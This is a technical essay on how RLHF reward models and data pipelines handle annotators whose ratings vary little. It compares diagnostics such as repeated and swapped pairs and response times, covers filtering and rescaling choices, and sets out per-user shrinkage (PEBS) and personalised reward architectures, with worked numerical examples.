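The ratio allows for users who keep to a narrow part of the scale, since both variances shrink together, but it doesn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt. Prompts on the same theme differ in severity, so careful distinctions between them also raise the ratio. An annotator who scores every prompt about child harm 100 and saves low scores for harmless questions would have a ratio of zero for that theme. A second annotator who scores the same prompts between 40 and 100, according to how serious they are, would have a higher ratio and a lower average. Annotators like these two would produce a negative correlation between the ratio and the average score even if both were perfectly reliable.

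The paper's best-known result is that, for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful, but the simulations in its appendix give 11.3%. With samples of five annotators, verdicts flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts when the samples came only from the less inconsistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the more inconsistent half. The 18.6% may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

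### Objections to the diagnosis

One objection to the whole approach is that models of noisy choice can already give each annotator their own error rate, so they might account for the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that non-attitudes should be excluded while constructed preferences require better questions, and that a single error rate cannot represent both. This seems right. They also argue that ordinary noise would not push harm ratings in one direction, but that argument depends on the −0.65 correlation and has the same weakness.

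A more worrying objection for research on low-variance users is that annotators may not be paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. They report no figures for that group, so the objection remains serious.

Averaging over a large dataset removes only errors that point in different directions, and it helps little in personalisation, where each user's model has only that user's ratings to go on. Repeating items costs money, but a small set of repeats is affordable for professional annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers may come to rely less on human feedback as they train models on tasks with checkable answers, but point out that safety training and personalisation still use human judgements. They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in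 other datasets, or whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

### Swapped order, clear cases and "no preference"

When users choose directly between two responses, the developer can also show the same pair again with the positions reversed. A user who always picks the response on the left will pick a different response the second time, while one who chooses at random will repeat their earlier choice half the time.

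Weak preferences are harder to detect. A person who picks A over B 75% of the time will make the same choice twice with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that agreement near 50% indicates non-attitudes, but 62.5% is not far above that. Distinguishing a weak preference from a non-attitude with reasonable confidence takes about 100 repeated pairs, so low agreement on a few pairs is not enough to conclude that a user has no preferences.

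A developer can test reliability with only a few judgements by using pairs in which one response is clearly better. The worse response might answer a different question or simply repeat the prompt. With ten such pairs, a person choosing at random has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right, while someone who gets each pair right 95% of the time has a 91% chance. If the user gives ratings instead, the developer should check which response scored higher and ignore the size of the gap, since a user who rates within a narrow range may put a terrible answer only four points below a good one. A user who passes is paying attention but may still be indifferent between ordinary responses.

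If raters have to choose between two responses, those who are indifferent must invent a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. They recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it. For low-variance users, separate options for "I like these equally" and "I can't tell" would help, because only the first expresses indifference. A person in a hurry can also click "no preference" every time, so the option should also be available when one answer is clearly better, such as when a correct answer is paired with an irrelevant one. Someone who chooses "no preference" there probably hasn't read the answers.

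### Response times

Response times can help tell weak preferences from erratic choices, because people who weigh two nearly equal options tend to take longer to choose than people who don't bother.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) formalises this with a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. The person gathers noisy evidence about two options and decides when the total reaches a barrier on either side. The drift v is the difference in how much the person likes the options, and the barrier a represents caution. Then

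P(choosing the preferred option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)), and

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av), or a² if v = 0.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a. Choices depend only on the product of a and v, but decision time also depends on a divided by v, so choices and decision times together determine both a and v.

In the first section, an erratic person with β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 1 had the same choice probabilities as a nearly indifferent one with β = 1 and a difference of 0.1. In this model, the erratic person takes 0.0025 units of time to decide on average, and the nearly indifferent person takes 0.25, a hundred times as long.

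Real differences in response time will be harder to see, because response times include reading as well as deciding. In the paper's simulations, which were based on three datasets of human choices, ignoring the time spent before weighing the options made little difference. That may not hold for AI responses, which vary in length and take much longer to read than to compare. A long pause can also come from distraction rather than hard thought, and the paper warns that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourced work, where people's focus varies.

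Response times helped most in identifying a person's favourite option when preferences were strong. A person with strong preferences makes the same choice every time, so the choices show little about how strong the preference is. When preferences were weak, response times added little but did no harm. They are therefore unlikely to reveal what a low-variance user likes, but they may show whether the user seems to be weighing the options at all.

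A related method works with people who each make only one choice. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate the average preference of an anonymous population whose members disagree. On a real dataset of choices between payments at different times, their estimate matched one made with the barrier already known, while an estimate from choices alone had a bias that more data didn't remove.

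Echenique and colleagues' main method assumes that everyone has the same barrier, which rules out differences in caution. It therefore takes a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference, even if the choice was a careless click after one second. They also discuss adjustments for barriers that differ. Developers would first have to collect response times, which standard preference datasets for language models do not record, though the paper notes that doing so costs almost nothing.

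### Changes during a session

A user can be reliable at the start of a session and careless by the end. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose auditing "rater state", a person's mood, attention and self-control while rating. Their main concern is that annotators under sustained stress might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort.

If many people's judgements shift in the same direction, averaging won't remove the shift. Suppose 20% of judgements come from people whose stress raises their probability of choosing the comforting response by 0.15. The overall probability then rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, say from 0.50 to 0.53, however many people take part.

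Strain may change preference ratings, but this is still a hypothesis. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no direct evidence of an effect on preference ratings. They suggest looking for drift in ratings within sessions, or after a run of distressing prompts, while controlling for topic, the model that wrote the responses and changes to the instructions. If ratings stay stable under those controls, the hypothesis is weaker.

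The same audit can show whether someone is a low-variance user only when tired. In PRISM, scores narrow after the opening turn anyway, so this comparison has to use opening turns only. A developer can do better by placing repeats both early and late in the session and calculating the noise separately for each. Repeats that are close together may make a user look more reliable than they are, because a bored person can give the same answer twice out of boredom.

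## Preparing the ratings: filtering, pairing and rescaling

Before training a reward model, developers usually turn scores into pairs, discard some of the pairs and put different users' scores on a common scale. Filtering can remove a low-variance user from the data entirely, and rescaling can make a four-point difference in that user's scores count as much as a 25-point difference in someone else's. Each step relies on an assumption about why the user's scores are close together, even if nobody has tested the user's ratings.

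### Pairs and near-ties

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, introduced a personalisation method, SynthesizeMe, and a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench. SynthesizeMe uses a language model to generate possible reasons why a user preferred certain responses, keeps the reasons that help to predict the user's other choices, and condenses them into a short description of the user. PersonalRewardBench tests personalised reward models on data from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models.

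Ryan and colleagues prepared the PRISM data by pairing every response with every other response from the same turn, then removing pairs in which the user's scores indicated less than a 10% difference in quality. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule for PRISM, which it uses to test a reward model that writes out a user's likely criteria before scoring a response.

If 10% means 10 points on the slider, the rule removes every pair from the user who scored four responses 66, 68, 72 and 74, because the largest gap is 8 points. The user who scored the same responses 5, 40, 70 and 95 keeps all six pairs, because the smallest gap is 25. Pairing alone had made these two users look equally decisive. Measuring the 10% relative to the lower score would let the first user keep one pair, 66 against 74. It would also be stricter for generous users, since 8 points is 12% of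 66 but only 9% of 90.

Less extreme users lose data too. The next table shows the share of pairs whose scores differ by less than 10 points, assuming a user's scores follow a bell curve.

| SD of the user's scores | Pairs removed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 15 | 36% |
| 25 | 22% |

A 10-point rule for removing near-ties discards good evidence from some users whose scores vary little. The rule is meant to remove noise, and for some users a small gap is often noise. The previous section described a user whose scores have a standard deviation of 25 and a reliability of 0.8. If this user scores one response 5 points above another, the chance that they really prefer it is only about 61%. For a user with the same reliability but a standard deviation of 4, the chance is about 96% for the same gap.

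A better threshold would depend on the user's own noise. The gap between two ratings of the same response has a standard deviation of about 16 points for the first user and about 2.5 for the second. A 5-point gap between two responses is therefore about a third of the first user's standard deviation and twice the second user's. Setting such a threshold requires repeated ratings, from the user or pooled across similar users.

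Even a well-chosen threshold removes the near-ties that show a user is indifferent, and without them the model defaults to average tastes. For a user whose ratings have a standard deviation of 8, the filter keeps the 38% of pairs with the largest gaps, and each enters the training data simply as a win for one response. A model trained on those wins will tend to overestimate how strongly the user feels.

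### The filters of PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues also applied three filters to both datasets. The counts show what remained after each one.

| Stage | PRISM pairs (users) | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 68,371 (1,396) | 33,000 (13,383) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 52,580 (1,294) | 10,092 (1,004) |
| Questions on which tastes could differ | 26,663 (734) | 3,927 (353) |
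| Pairs that divide the language-model judges | 16,705 (720) | 1,338 (131) |

The first PRISM figure, 68,371, is the number of rated responses in the dataset, so it is probably not a count of pairs.

The five-pair minimum ensures that a developer can learn from some of a user's pairs and test on others. It removed 102 PRISM users. An opening turn with four responses gives six pairs, so a participant who completed one would fall below the minimum only if near-ties had already been removed. Some of the 102 may therefore be low-variance users, but the counts do not separate the effect of near-ties from that of missing data.

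For the second filter, a language model classified each question by whether reasonable users could disagree about how to answer it. Its classifications matched 83% of the researchers' hand-assigned labels. The filter kept requests to explain gravity to a five-year-old and dropped requests to sort a list of numbers. It removed 560 of the remaining 1,294 PRISM users. Some of them probably ask an assistant mainly for facts, and their scores may vary little for that reason alone.

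For the last filter, five language models each compared the two responses in both orders, and the researchers removed pairs on which all five agreed. They reasoned that the better response in such pairs was too obvious to test personalisation. If one response was nonsense, for example, they thought a user who chose it had probably made a mistake or meant to mislead.

Removing obvious pairs makes sense for a benchmark of difficult, personal choices. But obvious pairs also show whether a low-variance user is reading the responses, so a developer should check each user's scores on them before removing the pairs. The remaining pairs are harder to interpret, because judges can disagree when a question is controversial or when two responses are about equally good.

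Results on PersonalRewardBench therefore cover about half of PRISM's users and 1% of Chatbot Arena's. Zhang and colleagues report that the smaller version of their model, P-GenRM, predicts 65.3% of the PRISM choices correctly. The near-tie rule removes the pairs of users who score everything between 66 and 74, so this figure is of little use for judging how well the model would predict their choices, though an assistant in ordinary use will still have such users.

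### Centring and z-scores

Rescaling keeps the user's scores but changes their units. The simplest method, mean-centring, subtracts the user's average score from each of their scores. A z-score also divides by the standard deviation of the user's scores:

centred score = score − user's average

z-score = (score − user's average) / standard deviation of the user's scores.

Both methods are common in recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a person will like. GroupLens, a 1994 system that recommended articles on the Usenet discussion network, predicted a reader's rating of an article by starting with that reader's average rating. It then added a weighted average of how far similar readers had rated the article above or below their own averages.

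*An Algorithmic Framework for Performing Collaborative Filtering* (Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues, 1999) and *An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2002) studied design choices in collaborative filtering systems. The 2002 study compared options including raw ratings, centred ratings and z-scores on 100,000 film ratings from 943 people. The researchers hid ten of each test user's ratings and measured how well each version of the system predicted them.

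*Trust your neighbors* (2021), a survey of these recommender systems, reports that an early study found centring and z-scores about equally good, while a later one found a larger benefit from z-scores. The survey recommends z-scores particularly for scales with many values, such as PRISM's slider, but warns that they more often lead to predictions outside the scale.

Suppose a low-variance user has an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 4, and similar users with a standard deviation of 25 all score a response 25 points above their own averages. Centring predicts that the low-variance user will give the response 95. Z-scoring treats the 25 points as one standard deviation, which is 4 points for this user, and predicts 74. If the user simply has a narrow scale, 74 is the better prediction.

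Dividing each user's scores by their standard deviation is risky when a low-variance user's ratings help train a model for everyone. The division gives every user's scores a standard deviation of 1, even scores that are pure noise. A two-point slip on the slider becomes half a standard deviation for a user with a standard deviation of 4, but less than a tenth for a user with one of 25. If the model minimises squared error, a one-point error in the first user's scores counts about 39 times as much as the same error in the second user's, because (25/4)² is about 39.

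Z-scoring can turn a one-point difference into an extreme value when a user is nearly a straightliner. If someone scores nine responses 70 and one response 71, the 71 has a z-score of 3, the same as if it had been 100. When all but one of n scores are identical, the remaining score has a z-score of magnitude √(n − 1), whatever the size of the difference. With 30 ratings, an accidental one-point difference gives a z-score of magnitude 5.4, which is likely to be among the most extreme values in the dataset.

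If a user gives every item the same score, their standard deviation is zero and their z-scores are undefined. *Trust your neighbors* introduces z-scores with an imaginary person who has rated everything 3 out of 5, so that a 5 from this person would mean more than a 5 from someone who alternates between 1 and 5. This makes sense if the person was saving the 5 for something special, but not if they were clicking the middle option without reading. The standard deviation is also uncertain when a user has few ratings. With 12 ratings, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7 times the measured one.

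Percentiles limit the damage from extreme values. *Flatter is better* (2019) proposes replacing each rating with its position among the user's own ratings. In its example, a rating of 4 is at the 80th percentile for Alice, who tends to rate low, but only at the 50th for Bob, who tends to rate high. The accidental 71 would then count only as the user's top score, no matter how far it was above the rest. But percentiles, like pairing, discard the size of the gaps between ratings.

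If the developer has measured a user's reliability with repeated ratings, they can avoid magnifying noise by multiplying each of the user's z-scores by that reliability. This shrinks the z-scores by a fifth for a user with a reliability of 0.8 and reduces them to zero for a user with a reliability of 0.

Centring assumes that a user's average reflects how they use the scale, not how satisfied they are. *Trust your neighbors* gives the example of someone who awards only top ratings, who may be easy to please, or hard to please but careful to choose only things they will like. Someone with a high average for AI responses may likewise be generous or may have seen better responses. Whether to centre makes no difference once the developer forms pairs, because pairing removes offsets.

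Z-scores add the assumption that everyone cares equally about the differences between responses. After rescaling, a perfectly reliable indifferent user, whose preferences are real but tiny, appears to have preferences as large as anyone's. If a developer then removed pairs whose ratings differed by less than 0.4 standard deviations, every user would lose about 22% of their pairs. This would keep most of the careful narrow-scale user's data, but also just as much data from a user who scored at random.

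### PEBS: a separate line for each user

Raj takes a different approach, called per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage (PEBS). PEBS estimates how each user's scores change with the reward model's scores, and moves the estimate towards the population average when the user's data are weak. "Empirical Bayes" means that the data from all users determine how far to move it. The method has five steps.

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences. For PRISM, Raj adapted the language model Qwen2.5-7B using preference pairs from 1,113 people. It picked the preferred response in 64% of pairs from 278 other people.
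2. For each user, fit a straight line that predicts the user's scores from the reward model's scores. This gives the user's own slope and offset.
3. Calculate how imprecise the slope is. Its sampling variance, V, is the variance of the noise divided by the number of ratings times the variance of the reward model's scores for the responses that the user rated.
4. Estimate how much true slopes differ between users. This variance, τ², is the variance of the fitted slopes minus the average V, or zero if the result is negative.
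5. Combine the user's own slope with the population slope, and do the same for the offset:

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

shrunk slope = ω × own slope + (1 − ω) × population slope.

The weight ω is close to 1 when the user has many ratings, the responses differ widely in quality, or the noise is small. If the data contain no sign that slopes differ between users, ω is 0 and every user gets the population slope.

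A flat user shows why the noise variance matters so much. Suppose this user has rated 12 responses, the reward model's scores for them have a variance of 1, and the user's own slope is 0. The population slope is 10 and τ² is 50. PEBS uses one noise variance for all users, which in this example is 400. Then

V = 400 / (12 × 1) = 33.3, ω = 50 / (50 + 33.3) = 0.6, and shrunk slope = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

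A noise variance of 400 means that scores typically fall 20 points from the user's line. That may be true of most users, but this user's scores have a standard deviation of only 4, so their own noise variance is 16. With that figure,

V = 16 / (12 × 1) = 1.33, ω = 50 / (50 + 1.33) = 0.974, and the shrunk slope is 0.026 × 10 = 0.26.

When a response's quality rises by two units, the developer predicts that this user's score will rise by 8 points using the shared noise variance, but by half a point using the user's own. With the shared variance, PEBS treats the user's flat slope as a likely accident of noisy data, even though scores this close together can't contain much noise. Conversely, it gives too much weight to the slopes of unusually noisy users.

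Using each user's own noise variance also has a drawback, because 12 ratings give only a rough estimate of it. For a straightliner who scores everything 50, the estimate is zero. V is then zero and ω is 1, so the developer becomes certain that the slope is 0, even though the ratings may mean nothing. A compromise is to shrink the noise variance as well. Averaging 16 and 400 gives 208 and a slope of about 2.6. The right weight for the user's own figure depends on how much the true noise variance differs between users.

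Raj's estimates for PRISM imply rather strong shrinkage of slopes. The slope variance is about 26, the offset variance about 116, and the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5. If the reward model's scores have a variance of 1, PEBS keeps 36% of the difference between a user's own slope and the population's when the user has 12 ratings, and 72% of the difference in offset. With 49 ratings, roughly the PRISM average, it keeps 70% and 91%. PEBS therefore needs far fewer ratings to estimate how high a user scores than to estimate how much they discriminate between responses.

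### What PEBS gains, and for whom

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings each. He divided each person's ratings into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. The errors below are root mean squared errors, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model's scores without adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
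| A separate line for each user, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduces the error by 8.58% compared with fitting one line for everyone. Most of this improvement comes from giving each user their own line, and shrinkage adds 0.4 points.

Most of the gain comes from shrinking the offsets, which reduces the error by 7.46% on its own, compared with 0.74% for shrinking only the slopes. The gain from offsets appears even when Raj shuffles the reward model's scores so that they carry no information about the responses. A developer can get most of the improvement by learning that one person usually scores around 70 and another around 50, without learning what either of them likes.

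Predicting the average works especially well for a low-variance user. If someone's scores stay around 70 with a standard deviation of 4, predicting 70 every time gives an error of about 4 points, far below the average PEBS error. A small error for this user therefore doesn't show that the model has learned their preferences. The shrunk slope can even make predictions slightly worse. If the flat user in the example continues to give scores unrelated to quality, a line with a slope of 4 has an error of about 5.7 points, compared with 4 for predicting 70 every time. PEBS is still much better than the population slope, which would have an error of 10.8 points even with the right offset.

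PEBS needs at least five ratings per user to predict better than the population line, a single line shared by all users. With about three ratings it predicts worse, and Raj advises developers to use the population line until a user has five. A correctly set shrinkage weight should not make predictions worse on average, so the result at three ratings suggests that the variances used to set the weight are poorly estimated when data are scarce. Without shrinkage, separate lines need 20 ratings per user to match the population line.

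More ratings do not protect every user from worse predictions. PEBS improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and made them worse for 28.1%. Raj points out that shrinkage pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average, so predictions may get worse for a group with unusual habits and little data. He recommends checking minority raters separately. A truly indifferent user faces the same risk because a slope near zero is unusual.

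The gain also depends on how similar the test data are to the training data. Random splits can put ratings from one conversation in both sets, so the model may benefit from training on how the user rated that conversation. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell to 5.88%, and offsets alone achieved a gain of 4.70%. P-GenRM reached 8.13% in the same test, though it needs more computation per prediction.

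Researchers can forecast the gain from PEBS with a small pilot, using the estimated variances and the number of ratings per user. The forecast for PRISM was 8.43%, close to the actual 8.58%. For MultiPref, a dataset with a five-point preference scale, the forecast was 17.96% but the actual gain was 0.47%. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, so it is unreliable for coarse scales.

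### Why pair accuracy stays the same

PEBS doesn't improve the prediction of which response a user prefers if the user's slope is positive, because multiplying two scores by the same positive number and adding the same offset leaves their order unchanged. In Raj's test, the model picked the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs both with one line for everyone and with PEBS. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative shrunk slope (−0.33).

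PEBS can therefore predict that a low-variance user will care less than others about a difference in quality, but not that they prefer short answers when the shared model prefers long ones. It would normally predict the same winner for Ana and Ben, even though they gave the same two responses opposite scores. If a user's true slope is negative, PEBS reverses their whole ranking, unless shrinkage pulls the estimated slope back above zero.

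Slopes affect the predicted probability of each choice. On held-out pairs, Raj found a 5.7% improvement in log-likelihood loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the user's choice. The gain was concentrated in a minority of users, and the median pair barely changed. Any improvement must come from the slopes, because an offset cancels out when the same user rates both responses. Raj instead links the gain to users with unusual offsets.

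The size of predicted gaps can also affect how a developer trains the assistant. Raj used the adjusted rewards to relabel preference pairs, trained new models on them, and reports that accuracy on unseen users rose by 8.8 percentage points for one base model and 12.9 for another. It is unclear how much of this gain came from PEBS. If the relabelling records only the winner of each pair, an adjustment with a positive slope gives the same labels as the original reward model. Relabelling with the unadjusted rewards would show whether the adjustment contributed anything.

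### Failures on other base models

Raj tested three reward models on human ratings from PRISM and PluriHarms, and the error fell in all six combinations. In the main test on PluriHarms, the gain was 9.66%, but shrinking only the slopes or only the offsets made predictions worse.

The failures came from HelpSteer2, a different kind of dataset. It contains scores for five qualities of a response, such as coherence and verbosity, but does not identify who gave them. Raj treated the five qualities as five raters. He trained reward models on the coherence scores and measured how much PEBS reduced the error in predicting them.

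| Base model | Gain when trained on coherence | Gain when trained on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | +42% | +43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | +20% (uncertain) | +42% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% | +43% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% | +43% |

Both columns give the change in error for coherence. A gain of −171% means that the error became nearly three times as large. The two models that failed gave nearly the same coherence score to many responses. This is the same problem as low variance in a user, except that the reward model's scores hardly vary, so the data provide little information about the slope. Raj does not claim that the bunched scores caused the failures. Still, a developer should check the spread of the reward model's scores before concluding from a fitted slope that a user is indifferent.

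### Three flat users compared

The scores of Elsa, Femi and Gwen, the invented users from the section on causes, each have a standard deviation of 3.9. Elsa has a small slope of 3, Femi has a slope of 15 but saw responses that barely differed, and Gwen's scores are pure noise. The next table gives the predicted gap between two new responses that differ by 2 units of quality.

Each user has 12 ratings, and the population values are the same as in the flat user's example. For the z-scores, the typical user has the population slope and noise, and rates responses as varied as those Elsa and Gwen saw. Gwen's fitted slope happens to be exactly 0.

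| User | True average gap | One slope for everyone | Z-scores | PEBS, shared noise variance | PEBS, own noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa | 6 | 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Femi | 30 | 20 | 3.3 | 20.9 | 30.0 |
| Gwen | 0 | 20 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 0.3 |

Z-scores give all three users the same prediction because they use only the standard deviation, which is the same for all three. PEBS also accounts for how much the responses differed. When the noise variance is 400, Femi's ratings provide little information about her slope, so her prediction is close to the population's. Elsa and Gwen gave similar scores to widely differing responses, so PEBS gives them smaller slopes. The last column is nearly perfect only because Elsa and Femi have no noise, which is impossible for real users.

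Once a developer knows why a user's scores are close together, they can choose how to prepare the ratings. If direct choices show that Elsa has clear preferences but uses a narrow range of the scale, it makes sense to stretch her scores and keep pairs with small score gaps. If she is indifferent, her scores should stay in their original units and her near-ties should stay in the data. Femi needs to rate more varied responses before anyone rescales her scores, and Gwen's ratings should carry little or no weight in training. When the cause is still unknown, it is safest to store the original scores and the reward model's score for each response, so that any ratings filtered out earlier are still available when the developer decides how to treat the user.

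## Building a reward model that can represent weak or uncertain preferences

A user's data can show almost no preference either because the user has almost none or because there is too little data to reveal one. One user may have made a hundred choices, split evenly between short and long replies, while another has made only two, one each way. The developer should predict that the first user doesn't care about length and that the second probably has the same tastes as most people. Whether a reward model treats them differently depends on how it represents a person and on the assumptions built into it for when data are scarce.

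All the models below learn from choices between two responses, so they can't distinguish erratic choices from weak preferences.

### Learned user embeddings

In P-RLHF, the method that Li and colleagues propose, each user has an embedding, a list of numbers that the language model processes along with the prompt. The embedding of user i is

eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ,

where everyone shares e₀ and the offset oᵢ belongs to one person. Someone who has given no feedback gets e₀ alone, which represents the preferences that users have in common.

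P-RLHF trains the language model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, but a reward is still implicit in the result. For a reward r, the best language model, after the usual penalty for moving away from its starting version π₀, is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / κ),

where κ is the strength of the penalty. If every response has the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and the best language model is π₀ itself. An indifferent user's offset would therefore have to undo the effect of preference training. The developer can't tell in advance which offset would do this, because the language model transforms the embedding in complicated ways. An offset of zero means average tastes.

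### Reward features with a weight for each user

Barreto and colleagues describe each response by d numerical features and each user by d weights:

r(x, y, u) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y).

The developer first trains the features φ on data from all raters, along with each rater's weights. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights. This second step is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur.

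Indifference is easy to represent here because it means all the weights are zero. Suppose two replies differ by 2 on a brevity feature and by −2 on a warmth feature. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 has a reward difference of 2 − 1 = 1 and chooses the briefer reply 73% of the time. A user with weights of 0.1 and 0.05 has a reward difference of 0.1 and chooses it 52% of the time.

Such small weights are hard to fit to little data. Suppose an indifferent user makes 30 choices by tossing a coin, and the model has 32 features. Unless some pairs repeat the same contrasts, some set of weights will predict all 30 choices correctly. Multiplying those weights by ten makes the predictions more confident and fits the choices better. Without a penalty on large weights, the weights keep growing until training stops, and the model predicts strong preferences for an indifferent user.

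A penalty that pulls the weights towards zero prevents this, but it also makes the model predict indifference for users with little data. That fits the coin-tosser but is a poor guess for most new users, who are more likely to share popular tastes.

Barreto and colleagues tested their reward model on synthetic raters, whose tastes they could control. They computed 13 features of each response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and defined each rater by whether it liked or disliked each feature, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible raters. A rater always chose the response with the higher total score across these features. The reward model, built on a small language model, did not receive the features and had to learn its own from the raters' choices.

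The researchers then tested the reward-feature model on 500 raters who had not contributed to training. With ten choices from each new rater, a version with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their other choices. Fitting new weights to the features of an ordinary reward model did no better than not personalising, so the features have to come from data that distinguish between raters. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, received the same ten examples in their prompts and performed at about chance. The reward-feature model adapted well with 30 choices, and further choices improved it only slightly.

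This experiment provides little evidence about low-variance users. Every synthetic rater had a weight of 1 or −1 on every feature, so none was indifferent to any feature, and none ever chose inconsistently. A second experiment used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of real people, but excluded every example on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. Accuracy would also be the wrong measure for an indifferent user, since no model can correctly predict random choices between two responses more than half the time on average.

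PReF is another model that builds each user's reward from shared base rewards. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that it can infer a user's reward from about ten responses.

### Weights that must add up to one

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use almost the same formula. Each user's reward is a weighted average of K shared reward functions, which they call a basis:

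r(x, y, u) = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w_K R_K(x, y), where every wₖ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_K = 1.

The restriction on the weights greatly affects users with weak preferences. If K is 1, the only possible weight is 1, so every user gets the same reward and the model isn't personalised.

Whether a model with two basis functions can represent a weak preference depends on what those functions have learned. Suppose R₁ favours y over y′ by 3 points and R₂ favours it by 1 point. Any weighted average lies between 1 and 3, so the model predicts that every user will choose y at least 73% of the time. It can't represent a user who is indifferent or who prefers y′.

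The model can represent indifference if the weighted basis functions cancel. If R₁ favours y by 3 points and R₂ favours y′ by 3 points, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a difference of zero. For a user who is indifferent in general, this has to happen for every pair of responses, so two basis functions must always favour opposite responses, by amounts in a fixed ratio. The only alternative is a flat basis function, which gives all responses to a prompt the same reward, so that an indifferent user can put all their weight on it. Training would produce a flat function only if enough users needed one.

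Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested LoRe on artificial users who often had opposite preferences in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. It predicted 51% of held-out choices with one basis function and 89% with two. Two functions that point in opposite directions can represent any strength of preference along a single dimension, including zero, if their scale is large enough.

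For new users, LoRe keeps the basis fixed and fits only the weights. If a user has made no choices yet, all weights fit equally well, so the prediction depends on the starting weights. Equal weights are a natural starting point, but they need not represent the average user. Suppose R₁ favours y by 3 points, R₂ favours the other response by 3 points, and users on average have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The average user's reward difference is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4, which predicts that they choose y 92% of the time. With equal starting weights, LoRe would instead predict 50% for a new user, as if they had no preference between the two responses.

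Bose and colleagues also describe PAL, an earlier model that can place each user at an "ideal point" among the responses and score a response by its distance from that point. Like LoRe, PAL has no separate parameter for indifference, so it represents a user as indifferent only if all the responses happen to be equally far from the user's ideal point.

### A population term plus a per-user term

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, removes LoRe's restriction and splits each user's weights in two. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers e(x, y), and the reward is

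r(x, y, u) = e(x, y)ᵀ V(w̄ + δᵤ).

The columns of V are the shared basis directions, w̄ contains the weights for the whole population, and δᵤ is how user u's weights differ from w̄. Weights can be negative, so even with one basis direction, a user can care about it more than average, less than average, or not at all, or prefer the opposite.

Training maximises the probability of the observed choices, minus the penalty

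λ_pop‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × (1/N) × Σᵤ‖Vδᵤ‖²,

where N is the number of users and ‖·‖ is the length of a direction. The second part pulls each user's departure towards zero. A user with no data therefore has δᵤ = 0 and gets the average user's reward.

To represent an indifferent user, the model needs Vδᵤ = −Vw̄, so that the per-user part cancels the population part. The penalty for this is the same as for a user who cares twice as much as the average user, and a quarter of the penalty for a user who has the opposite preferences at the usual strength. Only the user's own choices can provide evidence that outweighs this penalty.

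How many choices that takes depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose the average user has a reward difference of 2 in favour of y, and so chooses it 88% of the time. Suppose also that the penalty suits a population whose reward differences vary around 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Now suppose an indifferent user's choices split exactly evenly.

| Choices from the user | Predicted probability of choosing y |
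|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 100 | 52% |

After ten choices, the model still predicts that this user mildly shares the popular taste. New users in tests on PRISM often have only about ten comparisons each, so a model like this would represent few of them as indifferent, even if many were.

LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition also differ in how much each user affects the shared basis. Bose and colleagues average the loss within each user first, so someone with five comparisons affects the basis as much as someone with five hundred. Eldagla and colleagues pool all the comparisons, so users have influence in proportion to how much data they provide. Equal weighting represents occasional users more fairly, but it also gives a few careless choices more influence.

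| Model | Reward for a user with no data | What an indifferent user requires |
|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | The average user's | An offset that undoes preference training |
| Reward features, with a penalty towards zero | Zero for every response | All weights at zero |
| LoRe | Depends on the starting weights | Basis functions that cancel, or a flat one |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | The average user's | A per-user term that cancels the population term |

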